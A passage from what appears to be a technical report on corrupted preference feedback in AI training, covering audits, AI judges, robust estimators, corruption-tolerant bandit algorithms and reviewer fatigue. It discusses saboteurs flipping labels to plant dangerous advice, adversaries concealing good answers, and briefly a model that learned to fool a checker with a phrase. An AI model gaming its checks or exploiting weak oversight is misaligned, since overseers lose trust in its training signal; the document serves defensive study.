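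Linear regression is an encouraging exception when the corruption is unrelated to the features. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) proves that, under this condition, not knowing ε does not change how fast the interval shrinks. The same condition makes labelling errors random instead of systematic. But the proof covers numerical outcomes, not preference labels, and the developer needs a way to establish that the condition holds.

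### What random audits change

A trusted reviewer can provide the missing information by checking labels drawn at random. If 40 of 400 are wrong, the estimated corruption rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of about 3 percentage points. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the number of checks needed for a standard error of τ as

θ(1 − θ) / τ²

where θ is the share of correct items. The number is practically the same for a dataset of 100,000 items and one of ten million. Reducing the margin in the example to 1 percentage point would take about 3,500 checks.

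Rare corruption is much harder to find. If 0.1% of labels are bad, 400 checks have only a 33% chance of including one. It takes about 3,000 checks to raise the chance to 95%, and those would include only three bad labels on average, too few for a precise estimate. In a million comparisons, 0.1% is 1,000 bad labels, which could do real harm if a saboteur placed them all in one subject. If questions about household chemicals make up 0.5% of the dataset and contain all the bad labels, a fifth of the labels on that subject are bad. A developer who already suspected that subject would need only 14 checks within it for a 95% chance of finding a bad label.

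An audit that finds no errors is also useful, because it puts an upper limit on the corruption rate, ε. If 300 checks find no errors, a developer can be 95% confident that ε is no more than 1%. For 10,000 bell-shaped ratings, a median-based interval that Luo and Gao describe is about 0.33 standard deviations wide when the limit is 5% and 0.12 when it is 1%. They prove that with a limit of about 1/√n for n ratings, which is 1% here, an interval can be as narrow as if ε were known, apart from constant factors.

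The reviewer's mistakes limit what an audit can measure. If a reviewer is wrong 5% of the time at random, a true corruption rate of 10% appears as 14%, and a true rate of 0.1% appears as 5.1%. A developer can correct for reviewer error in the first case, but in the second, a tiny mistake in estimating the reviewer's error rate would be larger than the corruption rate. Honest disagreement also inflates the measured rate. At a margin of 1, even a perfect reviewer would disagree with 27% of honest labels, so an audit meant to estimate ε should use pairs with a clear winner or allow for the expected disagreement.

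Checking only the doubtful items gives the wrong overall error rate. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong among the 90% of items that a model is confident about, and 40% are wrong among the doubtful rest. The overall rate is 5.8%, but checking only the doubtful items gives 40%. Choi and colleagues instead sample at random within each confidence group and weight the results by group size. This gives a correct estimate even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

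One test of this estimated the accuracy of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from 200 checks. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points with the checks divided equally between groups and 2.5 with them divided in proportion to group size. By the formula above, random checks without grouping would give an error of about 2.8 points. Grouping therefore saves roughly a fifth of the checks if the developer divides them in proportion to group size, but makes the estimate worse if the developer divides them equally.

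An AI judge can check far more labels than a person, but its error rates must be known. If a judge accepts a share q of the labels, the share that is really correct is

θ = (q − FPR) / J

where FPR is its rate of accepting wrong labels and J is its net signal. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate these error rates from a small set of human-checked items. If a judge with an FPR of 30% and a J of 0.6 accepts 84% of a dataset, 90% of the labels are correct.

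Measuring the judge often takes more human work than it saves. In this example, it would take about three times as many human labels as a direct audit of the same precision, because dividing by J magnifies every error in the estimated rates. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings of a judge and a model. Only six saved human labels on a set of text questions, and none did on a harder set with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed.

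A developer who only wants to know whether a reward model is good doesn't need to estimate ε. If the reward model agrees with the reviewer on 320 of 400 random comparisons, its accuracy is 80%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. This figure applies only to answers like the ones in the sample, and reinforcement learning will change the answers.

### Warning signs between audits

Feedback can get worse after an audit, and a second audit may not detect the change. If the corruption rate rises from 10% to 13%, two audits of 400 labels each have only about a one-in-four chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Between audits, developers can watch for signs that take less work to check, although each misses some kinds of corruption.

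A sudden fall in agreement between raters can mean that some have become careless, or only that the new questions are harder. High agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are good, and even the correlation between judges' errors can mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions got worse. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes and choose a voting rule.

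A developer can check raters by mixing test questions with known answers into their work. If each question has two options, a rater who clicks at random has only about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. But test questions need undisputed answers, so the results reveal little about errors on difficult questions. A saboteur who lies only about household chemicals will pass unless the test covers that subject, and raters who recognise the test questions can answer them more carefully than the rest.

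Developers can check for drift in the feedback by tracking how often the longer answer wins, or how often new labels agree with the reward model. A sudden change is a reason to investigate, though new prompts or a new version of the language model can also cause one. A bias that was there from the start produces no change. Rising reward doesn't show that the feedback is sound either, since Zhu and Kang's model received more reward when trained on wrong answers than when trained with the correct key.

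Drift can also make a fixed judge less reliable, because the answers it judges change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a question of "future-proofing" in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. The checker described earlier, which a model learned to fool with a certain phrase, would still do well if retested on the original answers, so the developer has to audit answers from the current model.

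## What protection costs when the feedback was clean

A developer who cannot tell how bad the feedback is must still decide whether to train with a safeguard. That decision depends partly on how much the developer would lose by using the safeguard if the feedback was clean.

### Insurance against bad data

Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, compared rules for discarding suspicious measurements with fire insurance. A householder choosing a policy asks what the premium is, how much protection the policy gives if there is a fire, and how likely a fire is. Anscombe defined a rule's premium as the percentage by which it increases the variance of an estimate when all the data are good. Its protection is the reduction in error when some of the data are bad. Guttman and Smith (1969), in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples*, wrote both as fractions of the ordinary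 mean's squared error:

premium = (rule's error − mean's error) / mean's error, on clean data

protection = (mean's error − rule's error) / mean's error, on data with a bad value

Statisticians before Anscombe had judged rules for rejecting outliers by how many good measurements they threw away. A rule from 1884 discarded anything more than 3.37 standard deviations from the average, because this would lose only about one good measurement in a thousand. Anscombe thought the error of the final estimate mattered far more. With preference labels, too, the quality of the trained model matters far more than how many correct labels lose weight. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO produced better models than DPO even though it reduced the weight of some correct labels.

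Suppose 100 people rate an answer, and honest ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the mean, the median and Huber's estimate, which is a compromise between the two. In Huber's estimate, a rating's influence grows with its distance from the estimate, as it does in the mean, but stops growing beyond 1.345 standard deviations. In the last two columns, one rating is 20 standard deviations too high.

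| Estimate | Squared error, all ratings good | Premium | Squared error, one bad rating | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0100 | – | 0.050 | – |
| Median | 0.0157 | 57% | 0.016 | 68% |
| Huber's compromise | 0.0105 | 5% | 0.011 | 78% |

On clean data, the compromise needs about 5% more ratings to match the mean's precision, while the median needs 57% more. The compromise also gives better protection here. The Analytical Methods Committee (1989), in *Robust Statistics*, recommended this approach to chemists as a way to keep outlying measurements but give them less weight. The median is worth the extra ratings only when a large share of all ratings is bad. With 40% bad ratings, the worst-case error is about 0.97 standard deviations for the median and 1.25 for the compromise.

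Guttman and Smith list three assumptions behind this way of comparing rules: whatever spoils one measurement doesn't affect the others, computing and sampling are free, and nobody knows in advance which measurement is bad. Raters who share a bias violate the first assumption, and paying trusted reviewers violates the second.

### Learning while someone flips labels

The 100 ratings produce a single estimate, but in training an early mistake can also affect which feedback arrives later. Theorists study this problem as a dueling bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses two options and finds out only which one won.

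*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) analyses a version with an attacker. In each of T rounds, the learner receives a prompt and picks two answers, and a rater compares them according to a formula like Bradley and Terry's. The attacker sees both answers and the honest verdict, and can reverse up to C verdicts in total. The reward of an answer is a weighted sum of d known features. Regret is the total amount, over all rounds, by which the rewards of the two chosen answers fall short of the best available one.

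Their algorithm repeats four steps.

1. It estimates the feature weights from all earlier comparisons, counting some labels less than others.
2. It picks the two answers with the highest combined score, which includes a bonus for pairs whose outcome is uncertain.
3. It receives the label, which the attacker may have reversed.
4. It gives the label a weight of min{1, α/u} for use in later rounds.

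Here u measures how little the algorithm has explored the difference between the two answers. Much like the uncertainty from the Bayesian last layer, it falls as similar comparisons accumulate. With α = 0.1, a label in a well-explored direction (u = 0.05) keeps its full weight, while one with u = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.2.

A label's influence on the estimate is at most its weight multiplied by u, and this product never exceeds α. An attacker who flips C labels can therefore shift the estimate by at most about αC, whichever labels they choose. The developer sets a tolerance threshold C̄ in advance, and the algorithm makes α inversely proportional to it. If C is below C̄, the attacker's total influence is no larger than ordinary sampling error.

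Protection hurts performance on clean feedback because the algorithm also gives less weight to good labels in directions it has explored little. If the two options in each comparison differ in only one feature, a label gets its full weight only after the algorithm has collected the equivalent of about C̄²/d full-weight comparisons on that feature, where C̄ is the threshold and d is the number of features. With ten features, that is 1,000 comparisons for a threshold of 100 and 100,000 for a threshold of 1,000.

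Di and colleagues prove that regret is at most d√T + dC̄, ignoring constants and logarithms, if the attacker stays within the threshold. If the attacker exceeds it, the only guarantee is that regret grows no faster than T, which is also true of an algorithm that learns nothing. The table gives the bound for a million comparisons and ten features.

| Threshold C̄ | Share of all labels | Bound on regret | Increase |
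|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10,000 | – |
| 100 | 0.01% | 11,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 20,000 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 110,000 | 1,000% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1,010,000 | no useful guarantee |

These are upper bounds on regret, so actual regret could be much lower. A natural threshold is √T, which is 1,000 here, because raising the threshold from zero to √T at most doubles the bound. Beyond √T, the bound grows almost in proportion to the threshold.

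Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on d√T + dC in general, even when C is known. A developer who knows C therefore accepts extra regret only for the corruption that occurs, while one who doesn't know it accepts extra regret for all the corruption the threshold allows.

These bounds omit another factor, which grows when raters find some comparisons very one-sided. It is 4 if all pairs are near ties and about 22 if margins reach 3. For the logistic function, a second algorithm removes this factor from the part of the bound that grows with √T. The factor remains in the corruption part because an attacker who sees every pair can choose to flip the one-sided comparisons.

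### Why good clean performance limits tolerance

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, prove that every algorithm faces this trade-off. If an algorithm's regret on clean feedback never exceeds R, an attacker who sees its choices can make its regret grow in proportion to T with a total corruption of only about R/d. Their proof is for numerical rewards, but Di and colleagues apply the conclusion to comparisons as well.

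The lowest possible R is about d√T, so an algorithm that achieves it can fail once corruption reaches the order of √T. For a million comparisons, that is 1,000 labels, or 0.1%, up to constants.

An algorithm can have low regret on clean feedback only if it rarely tests unpromising answers. Suppose answers come in ten types, and each test of an inferior type adds one point of regret. An algorithm with a clean regret of 10,000 can make about 10,000 such tests, so it tests at least one type only about 1,000 times. If that type is actually the best, an attacker can hide this by spoiling the feedback on those 1,000 tests. The algorithm then receives the same feedback as it would in a clean run where that type is bad, so it avoids the best answers for nearly all of the million rounds. More frequent tests would force the attacker to spoil more feedback, but they would also increase regret when nobody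 is attacking.

As training runs get longer, √T becomes a smaller share of the labels. It is 1% of 10,000 comparisons, 0.1% of a million and 0.01% of 100 million. An algorithm that is near-optimal on clean feedback therefore becomes vulnerable to a smaller share of bad labels if an attacker can choose which ones to spoil. Random flips at the same rate would do far less harm, because few of them would fall on the rare tests that matter.

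An algorithm can tolerate more corruption if the developer accepts higher clean regret. In the example with ten features, increasing clean regret from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise the limit from about 1,000 bad labels to 10,000, or 1% of the total.

### Attackers who must commit in advance

A strong adversary sees the learner's choice before deciding whether to corrupt the feedback. A weak adversary has to decide how to corrupt the feedback on each possible answer without knowing which one the learner will pick.

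Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why this difference matters. Suppose a learner picks a certain answer 1% of the time. A strong adversary can wait until that answer comes up, so spoiling 50 tests uses 50 units of the budget. A weak adversary has to commit before the answer is picked, so it must corrupt about 5,000 rounds to spoil 50 tests, and all 5,000 count against the budget. Many algorithms also multiply the feedback on a rare answer by the inverse of its probability, which is 100 here. A strong adversary can exploit this by corrupting only the rounds where the rare answer comes up.

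Against a weak adversary, an algorithm can adapt to an unknown amount of corruption. He et al. point out that their method can do this when combined with COBE, a framework by Wei et al. The regret is then about d√T + dC′, where C′ is the sum over rounds of the largest corruption the adversary planned for any answer. When the feedback is clean, C′ is zero and the regret is nearly the best possible.

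This does not contradict the theorem of He and colleagues, because hiding the best type of answer requires much more corruption from a weak adversary than from a strong one. If the learner tests that type at random moments, the weak adversary has to plan the corruption for all million rounds. It needs about a million units of corruption for an attack that needed only 1,000 from a strong adversary.

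A hostile rater who reads both answers before voting is a strong adversary. A faulty answer key is closer to a weak adversary, because its mistakes exist before the model writes anything. Developers may be able to weaken a hostile rater by assigning comparisons at random. A rater who labels 1% of comparisons would then see only about ten of the 1,000 tests in the example, too few to hide the best type of answer. This protection fails if many raters cooperate or the attacker controls the labelling software.

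Strong adversaries remain hard to handle, even in recent theory. Di and Gu extend the d√T + dC bound to problems in which the true rewards change during the run, but their algorithm still takes the corruption budget as an input.

### Smaller training steps

The algorithms described so far estimate the weights of known features. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, studied a method closer to neural network training, in which each comparison moves the learner a small step towards better actions. They assume that quality has a single peak and falls off steadily around it. Their adversary sees each pair of actions and shifts the apparent difference in quality between them, like the term δ in the model of Bukharin and colleagues, but cannot set the vote directly.

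Smaller steps limit how far a bad comparison can move the learner, but also slow its learning from good ones. Cheng and colleagues make the step size proportional to T^(−s), where s is between 0.5 and 1. On some problems, regret on clean feedback is then at least of the order of T^s. Their upper bound on regret grows more slowly than T as long as the total corruption stays below the order of T^((1+s)/2). The table gives these values for T = 1,000,000, without constants or logarithms.

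| s | Step size compared with s = 0.5 | Clean regret, at least | Tolerated corruption, below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.6 | 1/4 | 4,000 | 63,000 |
| 0.75 | 1/32 | 32,000 | 178,000 |
| 0.9 | 1/251 | 251,000 | 501,000 |

Raising s from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the tolerated corruption less than sixfold but multiplies the minimum clean regret by 32. The guarantee is also weak near the limits in the last column, where the upper bound on regret is close to T.

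At s = 0.5, this method tolerates much more than √T, which is possible because the two theories make different assumptions. A learner can use the single peak to find good actions, and an adversary who only shifts apparent quality has less control over the votes than one who reverses them. Exactly how much tolerance adds to clean regret therefore depends on the problem. The table's lower bound on clean regret applies only to this method, whereas the theorem of He and colleagues covers every algorithm in their setting.

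Cheng and colleagues' worst-case results suggest that learning may not be easier when raters' errors fade with experience, although the researchers had hoped it would be. Even when the learner knows how quickly the errors fade, its regret can be of the order of d multiplied by the larger of √T and the total corruption.

### Premiums measured on clean labels

In experiments, protection can add much less error on clean feedback than these theories suggest. In the simulations with random flips, Luo and colleagues also tested each method on labels with no flips. The table shows the overall error in the estimated feature weights.

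| Labels flipped | DPO | RW-DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.162 | 0.178 | 0.445 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| 20% | 0.563 | 0.285 | 0.303 |
| 30% | 0.728 | 0.398 | 0.436 |
| 40% | 0.872 | 0.612 | 0.667 |

On clean labels, RW-DPO's error is 10% higher than DPO's. Anscombe defines the premium in terms of squared error, which makes it about 21% here. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, that increase is equivalent to discarding about a sixth of the data. With 10% of labels flipped, RW-DPO's error is 38% lower than DPO's.

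rDPO's error on clean labels is almost three times as high as DPO's. The two methods are identical when rDPO's assumed flip rate is zero, so the whole premium comes from correcting for flips that never happened. Some of the other methods that Luo and colleagues tested were also expensive. One of them discards the comparisons that fit worst, and its error was 0.722 on clean labels but only 0.304 with 10% or 20% of labels flipped. With no wrong labels to remove, it was probably discarding honest minority votes, which exaggerates how strongly raters prefer the better answer.

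RW-DPO avoids most of this loss because it keeps a label at full weight unless the label clearly conflicts with the model. However, the simulations may understate how much RW-DPO loses in practice, because a developer without clean labels for tuning might choose settings that correct too much.

The language model performed better with RW-DPO than without it, but the dataset probably already contained some errors, so this test doesn't show how RW-DPO affects performance when the feedback is clean.

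These small losses in performance are compatible with the theorem of He and colleagues. The experiments used fixed datasets and random flips, so no adversary chose which labels to corrupt after seeing the learner's choices. They show that protection against random errors can reduce performance only slightly, but the theorem concerns a strong adversary, and protection against one may still reduce performance substantially.

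### When protection pays

Let p be the chance that the feedback is compromised. On average, a safeguard is worth using if

p × loss averted > (1 − p) × premium

where the premium is now an absolute loss, in the same units as the loss averted. The break-even chance is

p = premium / (premium + loss averted)

Suppose a dataset's labels are either clean or have 10% flipped at random. RW-DPO adds 0.016 to the error if the labels are clean and averts 0.137 if some are flipped, so it lowers expected error when the chance of flipped labels is above about 10%. rDPO adds 0.283 and averts 0.145, so that chance has to be above 66%. With 30% flips instead of 10%, the thresholds fall to about 5% for RW-DPO and 49% for rDPO. Wrong labels are common in ordinary preference data, so a developer using such data has good reason to choose a method that adds as little error on clean labels as RW-DPO does.

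The severity of the harm can matter more than its probability. Suppose a safeguard lowers answer quality by one point on clean feedback, and the chance of compromise is 5%.

- **Mild harm.** Careless clicks would make the model somewhat less helpful, and the safeguard would avert a loss of 3 points. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points and the expected cost is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the safeguard isn't worth using. It would pay only if the chance of compromise were above 25%.
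- **Severe harm.** A saboteur would teach the model to give dangerous advice about household chemicals, which the developer considers as bad as losing 200 points. If the safeguard averts half of that loss, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 100 = 5 points, against the same expected cost of 0.95. The safeguard pays whenever the chance of compromise is above about 1%.

The same rule can help set the tolerance threshold in the algorithm of Di and colleagues. In the example with a million comparisons, raising the threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the bound on regret from 20,000 to 110,000. If the true number of bad labels lies between the two thresholds, regret under the lower one could reach about 1,000,000. If we treat these bounds as actual losses, the higher threshold gives a lower expected loss only if the chance that the number falls in that range is above about 9%.

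How much performance a safeguard sacrifices on clean feedback is easier to measure than how much harm it prevents. A developer can train with and without the safeguard on comparisons that trusted reviewers have checked, then compare the results, although a small checked set may not represent the full dataset. The harm prevented is much harder to estimate because it depends on how many labels are bad, whether the errors are random, and how much harm the resulting model would do. Random audits can set an upper limit on the plausible share of bad labels, but they provide little evidence about the chance of a rare, targeted attack.

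Anscombe observed that householders who know that fires happen don't worry much about the exact risk if the premium is moderate and the protection good. A developer can reason the same way about a method like RW-DPO, at least for random errors. With a more burdensome safeguard, the decision depends much more on the probability of compromise, which nobody knows. Householders also pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, because losing a house would hurt them far more than many small payments. A developer who feels the same way about a dangerous model should give that harm more weight, which makes protection worthwhile at a lower probability of compromise.

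## Combining the responses when reviewer time runs short

When feedback gets worse, more items look doubtful and need trusted review, but the reviewers' time stays the same. Escalation can therefore work well until demand exceeds that time, then fail suddenly when the feedback most needs correcting.

### How a review queue fails

Suppose one reviewer takes five minutes per item on average, and doubtful items arrive at random. Let ρ be the load, meaning the hours of review that arrive per hour of the reviewer's time. In the standard model of such a queue, an item waits on average

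5ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes

The average wait for review is 20 minutes at a load of 80%, 45 minutes at 90% and more than eight hours at 99%. At 100% or above, the queue keeps growing for as long as the load lasts. If the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a 25% rise in doubtful items brings the load to 100%.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares this wait with the time someone has to undo an agent's action. If the wait is longer, the operator has to add reviewers, escalate fewer actions, block that kind of action or refuse it by default. Training allows more delay, because a comparison can safely wait for days if the model does not learn from it in the meantime. But the model keeps changing, so a late verdict may concern answers it no longer writes.

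A pipeline can respond to a growing queue by escalating only the more doubtful items. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best rule for a system that either gives a language model's answer or sends the question to an expert. The system knows how confident the model is, and it should ask the expert when the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

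1 − M/c

Here c is the loss from a wrong answer, and M is the total loss from sending one more question for review, including the delay it causes for later ones. If c is 10 and M is 1 when the queue is empty, the system should ask whenever accuracy is below 90%. If a long queue adds 3 to M, the threshold falls to 60%.

The system has to estimate the model's accuracy from the expert's verdicts, but it gets no verdict on the answers it accepts. Suppose answers at some confidence level are 70% accurate and the threshold for accepting them is 80%. There is a 17% chance that the first five the expert checks are all correct. If the system relies on those five results, it will stop sending such answers to the expert and so never get the verdicts that would correct its estimate.

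Saketos and colleagues avoid this with a pessimistic estimate of accuracy. In a run of 50,000 questions, five correct answers out of five give an estimate of 7%, and reaching 80% takes 60 in a row. They prove that the extra loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions if every accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold, and roughly with the square root otherwise. On medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts answered each question before the next arrived, but was essential when they were slower.

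The theory assumes that experts are always right and that accuracy at each confidence level stays the same, but in training that accuracy can change as the model does. If reviewers stop checking confident answers, they will not see whether those answers get worse, so the pipeline also needs random audits.

### How reviewers perform under load

Reviewers can become less reliable as they review more items. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 is typical. The paper models a person's accuracy as rising briefly during a warm-up and then falling along an S-shaped curve. One of its example curves, applied to a 100-item session, gives 92% accuracy after 20 reviews, 73% after 50 and 53% after 80.

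One method learns which images to give to a person and which to an AI classifier, using both the image and the number of images the person has already judged. On four image datasets, it was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue, whatever share of the work went to people. But the people were simulated, so the experiment does not show how quickly real reviewers tire.

More review can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a program that scores 125 actions proposed by coding agents and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each additional review until it reaches 20%.

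| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything does harm because reviewing safe actions tires the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. This result follows from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and real reviewers might tire differently. The simulation still gives developers a reason to limit how many items each person reviews in a session.

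Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and those who rely on automation for a long time can lose the skill to spot its mistakes. Training on these approvals can make the problem worse. Tired reviewers are more likely to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the model learns to write more of them, and reviewers then check even less. Mitchell and colleagues base this argument on earlier research into automation and present the training loop as a possibility they have not measured.

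An overloaded team may also look efficient, because approving everything clears a queue quickly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such overload can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the items and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Managers can also check whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same. Both checks are forms of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to pass them without reviewing any better.

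### When reviewers see the answer first

Reviewers with plenty of time can still fail to correct a wrong answer if they see it before forming their own view. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this in two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually right, and its accuracy was 75%.

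In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to a language model, spending about seven minutes on each question. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They moved towards its wrong answers too, though less than towards its right ones. Their final accuracy was 71%, lower than if they had always accepted the model's answer. Participants who first read arguments for both options were not significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on questions that the model got wrong.

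People had much more time in the other experiment. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, and neither group did better than GPT-4 alone. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

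Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief. A wrong answer often contains several true statements, and a reader who confirms those may then trust the conclusion. Misleading search results could have had the same effect, and the experiment had no randomly assigned group without an AI answer. A separate group of ten people worked without an AI answer and also averaged 73%, but two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

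A developer can reduce this risk with little effort by hiding the original label and the AI's verdict until reviewers have recorded their own judgments. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same order for people who oversee agents.

### Giving people the cases they judge better

If reviewers can handle only a small share of the items, a developer should give them the ones they judge better than the AI does. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. People judged the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or lower, and the AI's verdict was used for the rest.

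| Who judges | Accuracy on all sentences | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people on uncertain sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate where it was unsure, so dividing the work between them was more accurate than using either alone. The benefit of evidence is probably smaller than the table suggests, because people gave the assisted verdicts in a later round and some had practised by then. When verdicts with and without evidence were collected at the same time, evidence raised individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on, which may slightly overstate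 the gain from dividing the work.

Quotations and search results improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better on sentences it had judged correctly but worse than unaided people on sentences it had misjudged. After more practice, people no longer benefited from the quotations and search results, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. A developer therefore has to keep testing whether the help works.

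The division worked much less well on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people 49.9%. The best division reached 69.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which limits what even a perfect division could add.

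The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence predicted its mistakes no better than chance, even though the people and the AI noticed different things. In one of these datasets, people were better at spotting manipulation and the AI was better at spotting technical threats. Dividing deception cases by type might therefore work better than dividing them by confidence, though Xu, Dahmani and colleagues did not test this. Their participants were not experts, and specialists might have added more on the science questions.

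### Specialists who can rule answers out

Sometimes no available reviewer knows the right answer, but several can each rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such verdicts to measure a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they pick one of the K options at random and ask the specialist in that option's field whether it is correct or can be ruled out.

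A correct model never chooses an option that a specialist has rightly ruled out, but a wrong model often avoids it by luck. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids it, the model's accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time has an accuracy of 70%. These verdicts contain less information than full answers, so the developer needs more of them for the same precision, by a factor of

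1 + (K − 2)/A

In this example, the factor is 3.9, so the method saves time only if a specialist can rule out an option in about a quarter of the time a full answer takes. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, the factor is 71.

Yin and colleagues also used these verdicts to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining calls to language models. The resulting systems beat systems designed by hand on science, mathematics and medical questions. The researchers generated the verdicts from known answers, so the tests did not include specialists who make mistakes or disagree about where their fields end. The method would also need adapting for ordinary comparisons, in which both answers may be partly right.

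### A pipeline with 500 reviews a day

Suppose a pipeline collects 10,000 comparisons a day and there is time for 500 trusted reviews. The developer reserves 100 of these for random audits, which leaves 400 for comparisons that an uncertainty measure flags.

On a normal day, the measure flags 3% of 10,000 comparisons, and reviewers check all 300 with time to spare. They can check at most 400 a day. If feedback gets worse and the measure flags 20%, they must leave 1,600 of the 2,000 flagged comparisons unchecked.

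Reviewers could check all 2,000 flagged labels by spending a fifth of the usual time on each. Suppose 40% of the flagged labels are wrong, careful reviewers are right 95% of the time, and hurried ones are right 65% of the time. The hurried reviewers would replace 800 wrong labels with 700 wrong verdicts, and the pipeline would treat those verdicts as correct. Checking 400 labels carefully in the same time would produce only 20 wrong verdicts.

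Keeping the other 1,600 for later is not much better, because after five such days the backlog is 8,000. Even if flags then return to 3%, the reviewers have time for only 100 old items a day and need 80 days to catch up. The developer should decide each day what to do with the comparisons nobody has checked.

If 40% of the 1,600 labels are wrong, training on all of them includes 640 bad labels, and skipping them all discards 960 good ones. The developer could also give them all less weight. Halving every weight has the same effect as using a random half of the labels. A robust method such as RW-DPO instead tries to reduce the weight of the wrong ones. In the language-model test described earlier, it reduced the weight of about 30% of flipped labels and 12% of the others. The table applies those rates and assumes that labels with reduced weight lose all their influence.

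The last two columns count 1 for each good label used and subtract λ for each bad one, as in the skipping rule.

| Treatment of the 1,600 | Bad labels used | Good labels lost | Net value at λ = 1 | Net value at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use all | 640 | 0 | 320 | −960 |
| Halve every weight | 320 | 480 | 160 | −480 |
| Reduce weights selectively | 448 | 115 | 397 | −499 |
| Skip all | 0 | 960 | 0 | 0 |

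Halving every weight is never the best choice here, because its value is always halfway between using all the labels and skipping them. Selective weighting is best when λ is between about 0.6 and 1.9, and skipping is best at higher values. The method may find fewer errors among flagged comparisons than in the whole dataset, since flagged comparisons all look doubtful already, and this would narrow the range in which selective weighting is best.

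Skipping can also limit what the model learns about particular subjects, which the table does not show. If most of the 1,600 comparisons are about medicine, the model will learn little about it until the feedback improves, so the developer should check which subjects are losing data.

### Why the audits must continue

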